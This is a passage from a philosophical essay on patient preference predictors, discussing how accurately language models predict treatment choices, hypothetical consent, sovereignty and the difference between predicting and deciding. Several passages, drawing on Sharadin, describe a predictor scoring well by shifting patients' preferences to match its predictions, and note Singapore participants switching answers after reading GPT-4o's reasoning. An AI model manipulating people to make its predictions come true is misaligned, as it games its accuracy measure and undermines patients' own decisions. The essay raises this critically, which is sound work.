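With the examples in the prompt, the eight language models scored between 51% and 64%, and several scored lower than they had without the examples. The success of the fitted models shows that the 20 choices contained enough information to predict the rest, but the language models failed to extract it. All eight language models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

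These results are not directly comparable. Judging which stranger deserves a kidney is different from choosing one's own treatment, and synthetic patients are different from real ones. The percentages also depend on how much people agree to begin with. If 70% of people want CPR, a program that answers "yes" for everybody is right 70% of the time without using any information about the individual.

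Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. If the organist's *c* is 40, giving her treatment A by mistake adds 6 months of survival but also a risk she considers as bad as losing 8 months, for a net loss of two months. For someone with a *c* of 100, the same mistake is equivalent to losing 14 months. A developer who knows the weights could report the average loss alongside accuracy.

### Correcting for people's own inconsistency

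People's answers can change from one week to the next, which limits how accurately a model can predict them. Park and colleagues therefore had their participants answer the surveys again two weeks later. They divided each model's agreement with a person by the agreement between that person's two sets of answers. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, this ratio was 85%.

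The 85% score is the models' raw agreement with participants divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers. In the study, participants repeated about 81% of their answers and the models matched about 69%. Earp and colleagues treat the ratio as a raw score when they describe an accuracy of about 85% that approaches people's own consistency, as does Marchegiani, who writes that the models were correct 84% of the time. The similar figure of 68% for surrogates is a coincidence, since they were predicting choices about medical treatment, not answers to a social survey.

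The correction is useful for comparing methods, but a person appointing a proxy should ask for the raw figure too. If the model picks the wrong treatment, she won't be comforted by the fact that she might have picked it herself on another day. The corrected score can also exceed 100%. Someone who has a 55% chance of choosing B each time she is asked will repeat her previous answer only about half the time, since 0.55² + 0.45² is 0.505. A model that always predicts B matches her 55% of the time, so its corrected score is 0.55/0.505, or about 109%.

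In the interview study, a model with the transcript in its prompt still made many mistakes, so Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to do worse. That is plausible, though nobody has shown it. Her claim that success with interviews is poor evidence for fine-tuning is better supported, because the two methods use personal information so differently. An interviewer can also ask about illness and death, which most people's emails rarely discuss.

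### Whether the answer comes from her

Marchegiani argues that a P4 is unnecessary if the patient's records contain clear evidence of her preferences and unhelpful if they don't. This argument assumes that the model should predict what the patient would have chosen and base that prediction on her own expressed values.

Marchegiani imagines a model trained on records that contain nothing relevant, which picks up a correlation between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support. Even if its prediction were correct, it would not be based on the patient's values. Earp and colleagues had suggested giving the more significant texts extra weight in training, and she replies that anyone who already knows which texts are significant can simply read them.

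A fitted choice model avoids this dilemma more easily than a P4 does. If the organist has answered 30 questions about other pairs of treatments, her answers can imply a choice between A and B even if none of them states it. Marchegiani's search tool would return the 30 answers and leave somebody to work out what follows from them. All of this evidence comes from her, and the model's formula draws an inference from it that a reader would struggle to make unaided. It is much less clear that fine-tuning on old letters does anything comparable.

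The dilemma also changes when the person is competent. Marchegiani's second requirement exists because an incapacitated patient never agreed to a treatment based on other people's habits. The organist could agree to it, and she might be content for the model to fall back on what most cancer patients prefer where her own papers don't address the question. But she would need to know when it was doing so, and she couldn't tell from a fluent answer in her own style. If she wants to be spared the decision, a folder of her own remarks would still leave it to her.

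Starke and Jox worry that a fine-tuned model may revert to whichever view was most common in its original training data, even if the patient held the opposite one, while still using her favorite phrases. Dickerson and colleagues found that language models do show strong preferences in moral choices. When choosing which patient should receive a kidney, the two DeepSeek models in their study always picked the younger one, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always picked the lighter drinker. The human participants also usually favored the younger patient, but made exceptions when that patient drank heavily and was in poor health.

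Further training can shift such views. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of the 132 participants, 3,960 in all, and the best model improved from 58.0% to 76.7% on decisions outside its training data. But this training moved the models towards the group as a whole. One patient could not supply thousands of decisions, and a model trained on only a few dozen might well keep its original views. The fine-tuned models also predicted indecision in the wrong cases. When participants could choose to flip a coin, the models missed more than three quarters of the times a person did so. This is a serious fault for the organist, who wants the choice back if she might go either way.

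Earp and colleagues reply to Starke and Jox that the two critics' own prototype suggests the technical problems can be solved. That does little to answer this objection, because the prototype contains no language model whose own views could affect the prediction. They also reply, more generally, that only experiments will settle the matter. The developer can run a simple one by asking the same question with the organist's letters removed, and again with a stranger's letters in their place. If the answer is B every time, her letters had no effect on it.

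### Many reasonable models

Sharadin's worry about how to weigh the evidence also applies to the choice of model, and better data would not remove it. Earp and colleagues list at least five methods for building a P4, and a developer could implement each in several reasonable ways. The resulting models will sometimes make different predictions for the same patient. Sharadin asks what principled way clinicians have of choosing between them.

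Even two simple formulas can agree on everything the organist has said and still disagree about her treatment. Suppose none of her practice questions involved a difference in risk of more than 10 points. One developer assumes that every point of risk weighs -0.04. Another assumes that the first 10 points weigh -0.04 each and any further points only -0.01, on the theory that people stop noticing. Both models fit her answers equally well, because they are identical up to 10 points. For treatment A's 20 extra points, the first subtracts 0.80 and gives a P(A) of 0.45, as before. The second subtracts 0.50, gives a P(A) of 0.52 and selects A. (These weights are invented too.)

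Predictors that use language models can disagree for further reasons. Sharadin notes that politeness, punctuation and word choice in a prompt can alter the output, that each model responds to different wording, and that fine-tuning can change which wording works. Dickerson and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave models the same kidney cases but described Patient B before Patient A. The new order changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's choice of patient in 43% of cases and Claude 3.5 Haiku's in 36%, but it never changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

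Earp and colleagues accept that wording matters, and they propose to test prompts systematically and combine the answers to several versions of a question. They add that people are also sensitive to how a question is framed. Averaging over prompts makes the output steadier, but it doesn't show that the steadier answer is the person's own, or settle which models to include in the average.

A competent person offers a better remedy because she can answer more questions. If two models disagree about a 20-point difference in risk, the developer can ask her about 20-point differences and see which model predicts her answers better. Sharadin's problem is hardest to solve when no more evidence about the patient can be collected. With the organist, the developer can use each disagreement between reasonable models to decide what to ask next. The remaining risk is that a hospital picks one model beforehand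 and never learns that another would have given a different answer.

### Testing the model on someone who can answer

Earp and colleagues admit that nobody can fully validate a prediction about an incapacitated patient. She may never have considered the question, she can't answer it now, and if she recovers, her illness may have changed her mind. They recommend testing predictors on competent people with hypothetical scenarios, as researchers have done with surrogates. The people in those tests stand in for the patients who will eventually need the tool, whereas the organist would be testing a model of herself for her own use.

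A person can check the model's answers, but doing so may change her own. In the Singapore study, participants agreed with GPT-4o's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%, the same percentage NUS Medicine cites for "an early prototype". But in nine of those 65 cases, the participant had chosen the opposite a few minutes earlier and switched after reading the model's reasoning. The recommendations matched participants' first answers in only 56 cases, or 75%.

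Even the 75% accuracy depended heavily on the scenarios. Most participants wanted CPR for a treatable infection, and most refused it if they had weeks to live. Based on the choices Sim and colleagues list, a rule that gave all 15 participants the majority's answer to each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 first answers. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4o because the rule uses the majority's answers in hindsight. Still, with all the personal information in its prompt, GPT-4o matched at most a few more answers than a rule that ignores the person.

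The nine reversals need not be a bad sign. Some participants may have noticed a consideration they had missed, as they might have in a talk with a good doctor. Others may have been swayed by confident wording. Developers should care about the difference because, as Sharadin describes, a system designed only to be as accurate as possible can succeed by predicting people's preferences or by making those preferences easier to predict, and nothing in the design favors the honest method. If the organist's hospital judges its model by how often she ends up agreeing with it, a model that persuades her will score better than one that only understands her preferences well.

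The developer can keep the model's reasoning from influencing the organist by storing each prediction before she sees the question and scoring it against the answer she gives on her own. The questions themselves can still influence her. One participant in Singapore said that the scenarios showed how "minute nuances" could shift her choice, and after the fourth scenario she lowered her tolerance for both pain and cost from 5 to 1. Answering 30 dilemmas may similarly help the organist form a preference she didn't have before. If she answered a few of the questions again some weeks later, the developer could also measure her own test-retest consistency instead of using an average taken from strangers.

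A test on one person is also imprecise. If the model gets 14 of 20 new questions right, it scores 70%, but its true accuracy for her could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (2025), an earlier report on the 50 synthetic cancer patients, gives the standard deviation of GPT-4's accuracy across patients as 7.8 percentage points in one version of the experiment and 10.9 in another. With 20 questions per patient, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 10 points. The variation is therefore no evidence that GPT-4 understood some of the patients better than others, and a high score for the organist might be luck. She would need to answer about 80 questions to narrow the range to about 10 points either way.

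Finally, a mismatch is not always the model's mistake. She told it to disregard her fear of dying, so on a bad day its answer should sometimes differ from hers. The developer can't tell these cases from ordinary errors without her help, and if she knows which answer came from the model, she may defer to it or resent it. It would be fairer to wait a few weeks, show her both answers to each disputed question without saying whose they are, and ask which one she stands by.

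## Appointing the model: whether consent to the proxy covers its decisions

Suppose the organist is happy with the model's test results and signs a statement telling the hospital to give her whichever treatment the model selects. A week later, it selects B. She has consented to the use of the model, but nobody has asked her about B. The only support for B itself is a prediction that she would choose it if she set aside her fear and her daughter's pleading. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, meaning consent that a person did not give but would have given under stated conditions.

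Philosophers disagree about whether hypothetical consent can justify anything. Enoch, who uses the example of two patients refusing blood transfusions for different reasons, begins with two reasons for thinking such consent worthless, but defends it within limits.

### Why hypothetical consent looks worthless

Consent is a power to change what other people may do, but it has this effect only when someone exercises it. If the organist lets a neighbour take her car, the neighbour is borrowing it, not stealing it. A doctor who tells a patient "you would have agreed" is describing hypothetical consent, which the patient never gave. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which does nothing for a thirsty person, and to a medal for a race that someone would have won.

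The other reason is what Enoch calls the transitivity argument. An unconscious woman needs a transfusion and would consent to it if she were awake. She would consent because she wants to go on living and cares about her family and her work. Those already look like good reasons to give her the blood, whether or not anyone mentions consent. Applied to her case, the argument has five steps:

1. Doctors may give her the transfusion in virtue of the fact that she would consent to it.
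2. She would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to live.
3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive. If X holds in virtue of Y, and Y holds in virtue of Z, then X holds in virtue of Z.
4. Therefore, doctors may give her the transfusion in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. Therefore, her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

Rejecting step 2 would mean saying that the patient's consent would have no grounds. That is implausible, because we imagine her awake so that she can respond to her reasons. Step 3 may fail when a patient would consent for a bad reason. "In virtue of" then describes a cause in step 2 but a justification in step 1, and the two may not connect. Enoch mostly sets such cases aside.

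Even if the argument succeeds, hypothetical consent could be evidence. Enoch's example is people who ask what Jesus would do. They may treat the answer as evidence of what is right without thinking that it makes anything right. On this view, the organist's model would have the standing of a well-informed adviser, and its selection of B would only be evidence that B suits her.

### How Enoch answers the transitivity argument

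Enoch accepts the first four steps but denies that the fifth follows. He compares hypothetical consent to solubility. A substance dissolves in water because of its physical structure, but different structures can make a substance soluble. If a substance affects an organism in a way that any soluble substance would have, the substance's solubility explains the effect better than its particular structure does.

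Likewise, the unconscious woman might consent because she fears death, because she enjoys life or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. Suppose doctors may give her blood in all of these cases, and only because she would consent. Then her consent justifies the transfusion, even though it rests on some further reason. Her enjoyment of life gives her a reason to accept the transfusion, but the doctors may go ahead because she would accept it.

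This reply works better for some hypothetical conditions than for others. Doctors can ask what a patient would say if she were conscious without caring why she would say it. But asking what she would say if she were rational requires them to judge which reasons are good, so the transitivity argument regains much of its force. The organist's instruction falls in between. She tells the developer which of her motives to count, but they count because they are hers, whether or not her doctors care for organ music. Enoch says something similar about deep commitments. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood has the same claim on her doctors as a Christian Scientist, and the doctors need not believe either doctrine.

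The remaining objection is that nobody has used the power to consent. Enoch answers it by asking why we want actual consent. Hypothetical water is useless because we want water to quench thirst, and hypothetical water can't do that. Hypothetical consent is useless only if it also fails to give us what we want from actual consent, and he thinks we want two separate things.

### Non-alienation, sovereignty and the salt

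In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) distinguishes autonomy as non-alienation from sovereignty. A person has autonomy as non-alienation over a matter to the extent that her own values or deep commitments determine how it goes. She has sovereignty over it if she has the last word, as a composer does over her score.

To separate the two, Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt at dinner. He tells her that he understands the risk, that it's his body and that he wants the salt. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy, even though no deep commitment of his is at stake and bland food doesn't stop him from writing his own life story. She wrongs him because how much salt he eats is his decision.

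Hypothetical consent can sometimes serve non-alienation. For example, a doctor who treats an unconscious believer as the patient would have wanted keeps the patient's life in line with her faith. But hypothetical consent cannot serve sovereignty. If Enoch has asked for the salt, it makes no difference that he would have declined it under other conditions. He makes the same point about a dictatorship whose laws fit everyone's deepest commitments. That fit counts in the dictatorship's favour, but it doesn't give the people a say in the laws.

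He adds that sovereignty no longer matters in the same way once a patient is unconscious. This may be why the designers of predictors could concentrate on matching a patient's values. But when the patient is competent, a good match doesn't settle who had final authority over the decision.

### One act of consent and one prediction

Enoch does not discuss proxies that people appoint for themselves, so applying his distinction to them extends his view. The organist gives actual consent to the model's appointment, as she would to an operation, but the model then selects B by predicting what she would choose.

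An accurate prediction serves a patient's non-alienation, whether or not she appointed the model, because she gets treatment that fits what she has cared about. But it does nothing for her sovereignty, because the model only predicts what she would say, and she has not said it herself. Any authority the model has over her treatment must therefore come from the appointment.

Defects in the appointment therefore matter a great deal. Enoch points out that handing a wallet to a threatening robber, even enthusiastically, does not make the robber its owner. The organist's signature would be suspect if the hospital had told her that using the model was the only way to get a decision in time. It would also be suspect if someone had let her think that a score corrected for people's own inconsistency, such as the 85% in the interview study, was the raw accuracy.

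### Why the authority might pass to the model's choice

People already create authority by consenting to it. Enoch mentions that if he accepts an arbitrator, she may gain the power to impose duties on him. Her ruling then binds him because he agreed to the arbitration, and nobody has to show that he would have agreed with the ruling itself.

The organist could give a model authority in the same way. *Sovereignty, authenticity and the patient preference predictor* defines a person's sovereign domain as the decisions that are properly hers to control. The organist's domain seems to include how she chooses between A and B as much as the choice itself. If a hospital let her pick either treatment but forbade her to leave the choice to a model, she would have less control over her care.

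The argument is strongest when she understands both treatments. Appointing the model then amounts to agreeing to A if the model selects A and to B if it selects B. This is actual but conditional consent, like agreeing to surgery if a biopsy finds cancer. When the model selects B, she has actually consented to B. Hypothetical consent is no longer needed, because the prediction only determines which part of her agreement applies.

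This works for a single choice between two familiar options. If she handed over ten such choices, there would be 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible courses of treatment, and she could not have considered them all.

### Why it might stop at the appointment

The model, not the organist, now decides whether she gets treatment A or B. Enoch observes that consent can make an act permissible without settling whether it will happen. The organist has permitted either treatment, but she has chosen only how the decision between them will be made.

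A free choice can also leave a person with less freedom afterwards. Enoch's examples of people whose lives lack autonomy include a cult member who follows the leader's detailed rules exactly. He allows that the cult member may have chosen this life and be fully responsible for it. Similarly, voters might freely elect a dictator for life, but the decrees he issued twenty years later would hardly be acts of self-government.

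Some writers on consent would go further and require the doctor to ask the organist about B. Lillehammer describes a widely held view that failing to get a person's consent to a specific interaction fails to respect her as an autonomous agent. *Artificial Intelligence and Delegated Decision-Making* makes a similar argument about patients who cannot decide, claiming that even highly accurate predictions "reconstruct probabilities, not authorship". On this account, a decision on a patient's behalf gets its legitimacy from a will she has thought about and expressed herself. The organist has expressed such a will, but mainly about using the model.

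The biopsy comparison is a good answer to the demand for specific consent. If she knew what B involved and agreed to it on a condition, her doctor has her consent once that condition is met. The comparison is a weaker answer to the point about the last word. A patient who agrees to surgery if she has cancer has decided for herself that cancer is a reason for surgery. Someone who tells a model to "decide as I would" has made no comparable decision about whether extra months are worth numb fingers.

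The organist's actual instruction comes closer, because in it she states that her playing matters most and her fear should not count, and to that extent she has chosen the reasons for B. But a developer can reverse the selection by giving her diaries double weight, and she decided nothing about that. So the appointment can make B permissible while leaving it only partly her own decision, to a degree that depends on how much of the reasoning she supplied.

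### How specific consent has to be

Marco Annoni and the P4's designers have had a related argument about incapacitated patients. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, rejects the assumption that substituted judgment with a P4 can respect the autonomy of someone who has lost capacity. He also denies that satisfying a patient's treatment preferences is enough to respect their autonomy. He argues that extending agency beyond first-person decisions causes problems in ordinary medicine, and gives the example of a secretly given placebo.

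Annoni does not oppose P4s. In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, he would justify them by benefits he considers important but distinct from autonomy, such as honouring a patient's unique identity and easing the burden on surrogates.

Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 would respect the autonomy a patient used to have, and that they never claimed incapacitated patients retain some autonomy. They describe respect for autonomy as a spectrum. Deferring to a person's competent decision usually respects her autonomy most. If she can no longer decide, following the values she held while competent still respects it more than relying on other people's views of her best interests does.

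They also argue that Annoni's standard, which they quote as "explicit, first-person, actual and specific consent", would rule out practices that bioethicists generally accept. Their examples are advance directives, broad consent to future research on stored samples, emergency treatment of unconscious patients and repeat prescriptions.

These practices support a chosen proxy to different degrees. Emergency treatment doesn't support one at all, because the organist is awake. Someone who writes an advance directive makes at least some of the decisions herself, and a patient who renews a prescription gets a drug she has already agreed to take. Broad consent is the closest parallel, since a donor agrees once and researchers later choose studies she may never hear about. But those studies use a stored sample and do nothing more to her body. Enoch holds that sovereignty matters far more in some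 areas than in others, and that in sex no hypothetical consent can replace actual consent. The organist should have more say in a choice that could shorten her expected life by six months or take away the use of her fingers than a donor needs in a study of her frozen blood.

By Annoni's standard, the organist's appointment of the model is explicit, first-person and actual. The model's selection of B is specific enough only if her agreement to the model counts as conditional agreement to B. Otherwise, the selection may honour her identity and spare her a burden, but it is not an exercise of her autonomy. Unlike an incapacitated patient, she can say whether she wants those benefits, and wanting them is a respectable reason to appoint the model.

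On the spectrum that Earp and colleagues describe, the organist's own choice between A and B would come first, since she can still make it. In their later paper, they argue that if a patient is known to have wanted a P4, using it should be the presumptive option, though the humans involved should remain responsible for the decision. Extended to competent people, the spectrum suggests that letting an appointed model choose the organist's treatment respects her autonomy less than letting her choose, but more than relying on a doctor's unrequested judgment about what is best for her. That seems about right, and it allows the model's choice to be partly hers.

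### What she learns, and when

Her say over the treatment also depends on what happens after the model selects B. In each of the following cases, she has signed the same appointment and the model has selected B.

**She approves the result.** Her doctor tells her that the model selected B, and she tells him to go ahead. This is actual, specific consent, so the doctor no longer needs to rely on the appointment. Even someone who thinks that consent to the proxy doesn't cover its decisions can accept this case. But the model has only advised her, and if she dreaded deciding, she has still had to do it.

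**She can veto it.** On Monday the hospital tells her that B will start on Friday unless she objects, and she says nothing. Her silence is not consent, because she has not used her power to give it, but she still has the last word because she could have objected. In Enoch's example, he is sovereign over his salt even at dinners where he never asks for it. Her consent comes from appointing the model, and the veto leaves her the last word, so she keeps much of what a binding proxy would take away.

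For this to work, she must be able to use the veto, which means receiving the message, understanding it and having time to answer. She has no real chance to object if the notice is sent while she is sedated, or if using the veto means losing her place on the treatment list.

**She learns of it afterwards.** Staff begin B on Friday and tell her on Monday. If her consent to the model as proxy covers its choice, they have done what she asked. If it doesn't, she lost the last word when treatment began. If B consists of six monthly infusions and she can switch to A after the first, she can still decide about the other five, but if B is an operation, it is too late for her to decide.

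She may be glad when she hears. Enoch suggests that a man who stumbled into his career might make it more his own by endorsing it later, and the organist could come to endorse B in the same way. Doing so would help with non-alienation, but it would not show that she had decided on B. Enoch also warns against relying too much on how patients feel afterwards. He argues that a Christian Scientist might be happy to have received blood, but that giving it to her would still have been more troubling than giving it to someone who merely feared needles.

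**She never learns of it.** Perhaps she asked the staff not to tell her, and the infusions for A and B look alike. The case for letting authority pass is strong here, because telling her would go against her own instruction. But she never has the final say on B, since she can cancel the appointment but can't object to a selection she doesn't know about. If the model is right, her treatment fits her commitments in the same way that the well-meaning dictator's laws fit everyone's commitments.

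If the hospital hides the selection from the organist without her agreement, it goes beyond the appointment, and her case resembles the secret placebo. Enoch thinks hiding a transfusion from the Christian Scientist would be worse than hiding one from the man who fears needles, because it would go against something deeper in her. By the same reasoning, hiding from the organist that she was getting A, which has a higher risk of numb fingers, would be worse than hiding which of two similar painkillers she had taken.

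### When she disagrees with an accurate model

Suppose the model selects B and, when she hears this, she says she wants A. The model's prediction may still be accurate, because she asked it to predict her commitments, not her choice on the day.

Schwan, in *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters*, gives an everyday example of this conflict. Hugo is running late for a lunchtime talk, and you offer to pick up food for him. You know he has recently decided to eat fewer carbohydrates, but when you text him, he asks for a hoagie (a large filled roll) instead of a salad. Schwan thinks it would normally be wrong to make sure Hugo got the salad anyway, even though it fits his diet better.

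Suppose Hugo had also appointed you last week, by telling you to bring him whatever suited his diet. That was a real decision too, and it conflicts with his text. A better prediction won't settle which one counts. The natural reading is that his text cancels the earlier request, at least for today. The organist's "I want A" cancels her appointment of the model in the same way. The model's accuracy doesn't change this, because she may agree that B fits her commitments better and still want A. If she has capacity, her doctor should give her A, just as doctors should give blood to the weak-willed Christian Scientist who asks for it.

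The organist can give the model authority over her treatment and still take it back. A company usually can't withdraw from arbitration just because it dislikes the ruling, but the other party to the arbitration accepted the same terms and has a claim to the result. Nobody else has a claim to the organist's receiving B.

It is harder for her doctor to know what to do if she appointed the model because she expected to panic and ask for A, since she meant that earlier decision to hold even then. The salt example supports following her current decision, but only weakly, because Enoch never asked his daughter to ignore him at dinner.

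### Whether a friend or a coin would have the same authority

The organist could also let the choirmaster, who has known her for thirty years, choose for her. If she signed the same statement with his name in place of the model's, her doctors would have the same permission to follow his choice. And if her authority covers only the appointment of the model and not its decision, the same is true of the choirmaster, because having a human proxy does not make his choice of B her own.

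The choirmaster has some advantages over the model, since he can ask her a question, notice that she has changed or refuse to choose. If Um is right that appointing a surrogate means entrusting someone with responsibility, he can also accept that responsibility and answer to her for what he does. But he may choose B because he needs an organist, and she could fairly say that she never authorised him to decide for that reason. The model has no such motive, but its developer can also break her terms, for instance by using the diary entries from after her diagnosis, which she excluded. Her consent covers only choices made on the terms she set, so in both cases the proxy has no authority to choose B, even if B is the better treatment for her.

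She could also leave the choice to a coin. A and B are both medically acceptable, and her doctors would have little reason to refuse if she tossed a coin at home and told them the result. If she asked the hospital to toss it for her, she would give the coin as much authority as she gives the model by appointing it, and the model's similarity to her adds no further authority.

The coin's authority is more secure in one respect. It isn't meant to represent her, so her consent covers either result as long as the coin is fair. Her consent to a model that decides "as I would" covers B only if the model does roughly what she was told it does. If its selections turned out to be unrelated to her letters, she would have good grounds to say she had never agreed to them.

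The likeness matters for non-alienation. If her *c* is 40, she loses two months by getting A by mistake. A coin makes that mistake half the time, for an average loss of one month. A model with a 70% chance of selecting B reduces the average loss to 0.6 months, a gain of about 12 days. Someone with a *c* of 100 loses 14 months by the same mistake, so her average loss is 7 months with the coin and 4.2 with the model, a difference of nearly three months. These figures probably overstate the model's advantage in the organist's case, since predictors do worse on close choices. If she has no preference between A and B, the coin is just as good for her and doesn't require access to her letters.

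Her doctor won't think she wants B just because the coin came up B, but a model that resembles her could mislead him. If it writes a page in her style about why she would give up six months to keep playing, he may take the page for her consent and stop asking her, even though it has no authority beyond that of the statement she signed.

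## Judging what is lost when the person does not deliberate

Real predictors make mistakes, and people can appoint them carelessly. Suppose instead that the organist appointed her model freely, understanding what she was doing, and that it always selects the treatment she would have chosen after a week of careful thought on the terms she set. This time it selects B. If she has still lost something, it must be a benefit of deciding for herself other than getting the right treatment.

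The obvious candidate is the decision itself. The model has correctly predicted a decision, but she has not made one.

### Predicting and deciding

A player might believe she will lose tomorrow's match because her opponent is stronger, or because she has decided to throw it. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, uses this contrast to separate two questions that can lead the player to the same belief. Anybody can ask whether she will lose, and the answer depends on evidence, such as how well her opponent has been playing. Only the player can settle whether *to* lose, and she settles it with reasons for losing, such as saving her strength.

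Hampshire and Hart (1958), in *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, argued that a person can become certain of what she will do either from evidence or by deciding, but not by combining the two. While she is still making up her mind, she can't be certain what she will choose, and once her reasons have made her certain, she has chosen. If her certainty comes only from her past record, she is treating the action as something that will happen to her.

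Hampshire took a similar view of wants and beliefs. A review of his work in The New York Review of Books gives the example of Lee Harvey Oswald, who shot President Kennedy. We can expect a psychologist who says that Oswald wanted to escape to offer evidence, but it would be odd to ask Oswald for evidence when he says, "I want to escape."

In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, Moran connects such differences to the first-person and third-person perspectives that people can take on themselves. In the book itself, he contrasts a theoretical stance, from which someone finds out what she wants much as a biographer would, with a deliberative stance, from which she makes up her mind. The organist takes the theoretical stance when she rereads her diaries to see how much her playing has meant to her, and the deliberative stance when she asks whether it is worth six months of life. A model can't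 make up her mind for her, though it can find out what she wants as a biographer would.

Moran's *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* takes up critics' question of what is wrong with being a spectator of oneself. Stephen White's *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) gives an example. A friend who has come into some money says he will probably gamble it away at the track. You suggest savings or home repairs. He agrees that these would be better but says you have missed his point, because he is only predicting what he will do, and anyone who knows him would predict the same. White sees this as a kind of bad faith, Jean-Paul Sartre's term for deceiving oneself about one's own freedom.

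The organist would sound like the gambler if her only answer to "What do you want?" were "The model predicts I'd choose B." But the gambler's prediction can come true only if he goes to the track and places the bets. Hieronymi makes the same point with a case in which neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you that it will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. Even if you believe them, you won't walk intentionally until you decide to, so the chip has to make you decide. The organist can receive treatment B without making such a decision, because a nurse can give her the infusion. A proxy can therefore replace her decisions about what others do to her, but not about what she does herself.

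### Whether believing the model settles the matter

According to *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, several theories share the view that a decision concludes deliberation and implies a belief about what one will do. When the organist hears that the model has selected B, and trusts it, she comes to believe without deliberating that she would choose B. She has not made up her mind, though she may feel as if she had.

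Some philosophers think a trusted prediction would even stop the organist from deliberating. Isaac Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, holds that someone choosing between options should regard each as a serious possibility. If the organist is absolutely certain that she will choose B, she has ruled out A and has nothing left to choose between. On this view, anyone who saw a perfect model's prediction of their choice and fully trusted it could not deliberate.

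Hieronymi disagrees. In one of her cases, your best friend is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust her enough to be confident too. You still haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons the way she expects you to. You gradually come to see them that way, and you decide to adopt. You never had to doubt your friend, and your growing conviction would only confirm how well she knows you.

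She explains this by distinguishing whether an outcome is certain from whether it depends on your decision. A genetic condition might have a 30% chance of becoming terminal, whatever the patient does. The outcome is uncertain, but deliberating about changing it would be unreasonable because no decision would affect it. The adoption is certain but depends entirely on your decision, so you have good reason to deliberate.

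This seems right, so the terms of the organist's appointment matter. If she can still cancel it, she can believe the prediction, think the treatments over and decide on B for her own reasons. If she has given up the power to cancel, her treatment no longer depends on anything she decides, and she can only plan around it. She would be in bad faith if she kept the power to cancel but told herself that the model had left her no choice. She could truthfully say that she decided to let the model settle the question.

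The organist can also use a prediction about herself as a reason, but some ways of doing so are objectionable. Hieronymi discusses White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. He expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later, so he tells it now, while doing so will make him popular. In another version, he tells it now because he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would do his friend much more harm. White objects only to the first Pierre, who treats his own weakness as an opportunity. Suppose the model predicts that the organist will give in to her daughter by Friday, which she would regard as a mistake. She could reasonably respond by asking her daughter to stay away until Saturday. But if she takes A today because she would give in anyway and wants to enjoy her daughter's gratitude sooner, she is reasoning like the first Pierre.

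### When hearing the prediction changes the answer

Hieronymi's friend is useful because you trust her, but trusting a prediction can also make it come true. Sharadin's *Predicting and Preferring* discusses performative prediction, the machine-learning term for a prediction that affects what it predicts. If a hedge fund's model predicts that a share will fall and the fund publicly bets against the share, other investors may lose confidence and sell. Music and video services show people more of what a model predicts they will like, and people tend to grow fonder of what they encounter often. Sharadin thinks that merely telling someone she prefers something makes her somewhat more likely to prefer it.

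The assumption of perfect accuracy is harder to apply when a prediction can change the person's preference. Suppose the organist is wavering between two treatments and would come to prefer whichever one the model predicted. Either prediction would be correct, so accuracy alone can't determine which one the model should make. A perfect proxy for her must therefore predict what she would choose without hearing the prediction, and if she has no preference until she hears it, there may be no such choice to predict.

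Sharadin objects to changing a patient's preferences to make a predictor more accurate, though he does not think a predictor must have no effect on what people want. In an imagined conversation, a doctor tells a patient that the hospital's model, Happy Patient, has predicted that she prefers radiation to surgery. When she says she prefers surgery, he offers her statistics on surgical deaths and gruesome pictures because her preference lowers the model's accuracy score. A hospital can stop rewarding doctors for the model's accuracy, but developers cannot yet give a comparable assurance that the model itself will not change patients' preferences to improve its accuracy. Sharadin thinks research ethics boards should block trials on patients until developers can.

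Still, a preference that starts with a prediction can become a decision. If the organist hears "B", compares the treatments again and concludes that playing is worth six months to her, she has made a decision, even though the prediction prompted it. She has not made one if she comes to prefer B only because the model predicted it.

### Whether statistics are the wrong grounds

Even if the organist never hears the prediction, she might object to how the model made it. A model could predict her choice correctly by interpreting her letters, or by relying on the fact that women with her shopping habits nearly always choose B.

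In *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, Sharadin (2018) compares the second possibility to a puzzle from law. A blue bus hits Jane's car. Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the blue buses in her city, and Red Bus Company runs the rest. A somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to Red Bus Company. If the witness is right 80% of the time, there is still about a 96% chance that it belonged to Blue Bus Company. A civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, but most American courts would not find against Blue Bus Company on such evidence. Legal scholars generally want some evidence about this particular bus, no matter how lopsided the statistics are.

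In the medical version, you have written an advance directive refusing extensive palliative care. An accident then leaves you incapacitated. The hospital's ethics board notes that 99.94% of people like you prefer such care, concludes that you must be mistaken about yourself and overrides the directive. Sharadin stresses that nobody proposes using a PPP this way. Yet the board may well be right about what you prefer. If one directive in a hundred misstates its author's preference, and this mistake is as common among people who prefer the care as among those who don't, there is about a 94% chance that you would prefer the care.

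You would still feel wronged, and Sharadin asks what your complaint could be. It can't be that you are probably missing out on the treatment you prefer, and he thinks it would be odd to care about having the directive followed merely because you wrote it. The difference between predicting and deciding suggests another complaint. The board treated your directive as testimony about your preferences, like the witness's statement about the bus, and found stronger evidence on the other side. But if you wrote the directive to decide the matter, its accuracy as testimony doesn't matter. This complaint is much weaker in Sharadin's case, because he stipulates that you wrote the directive only to make it more likely that you would get what you prefer.

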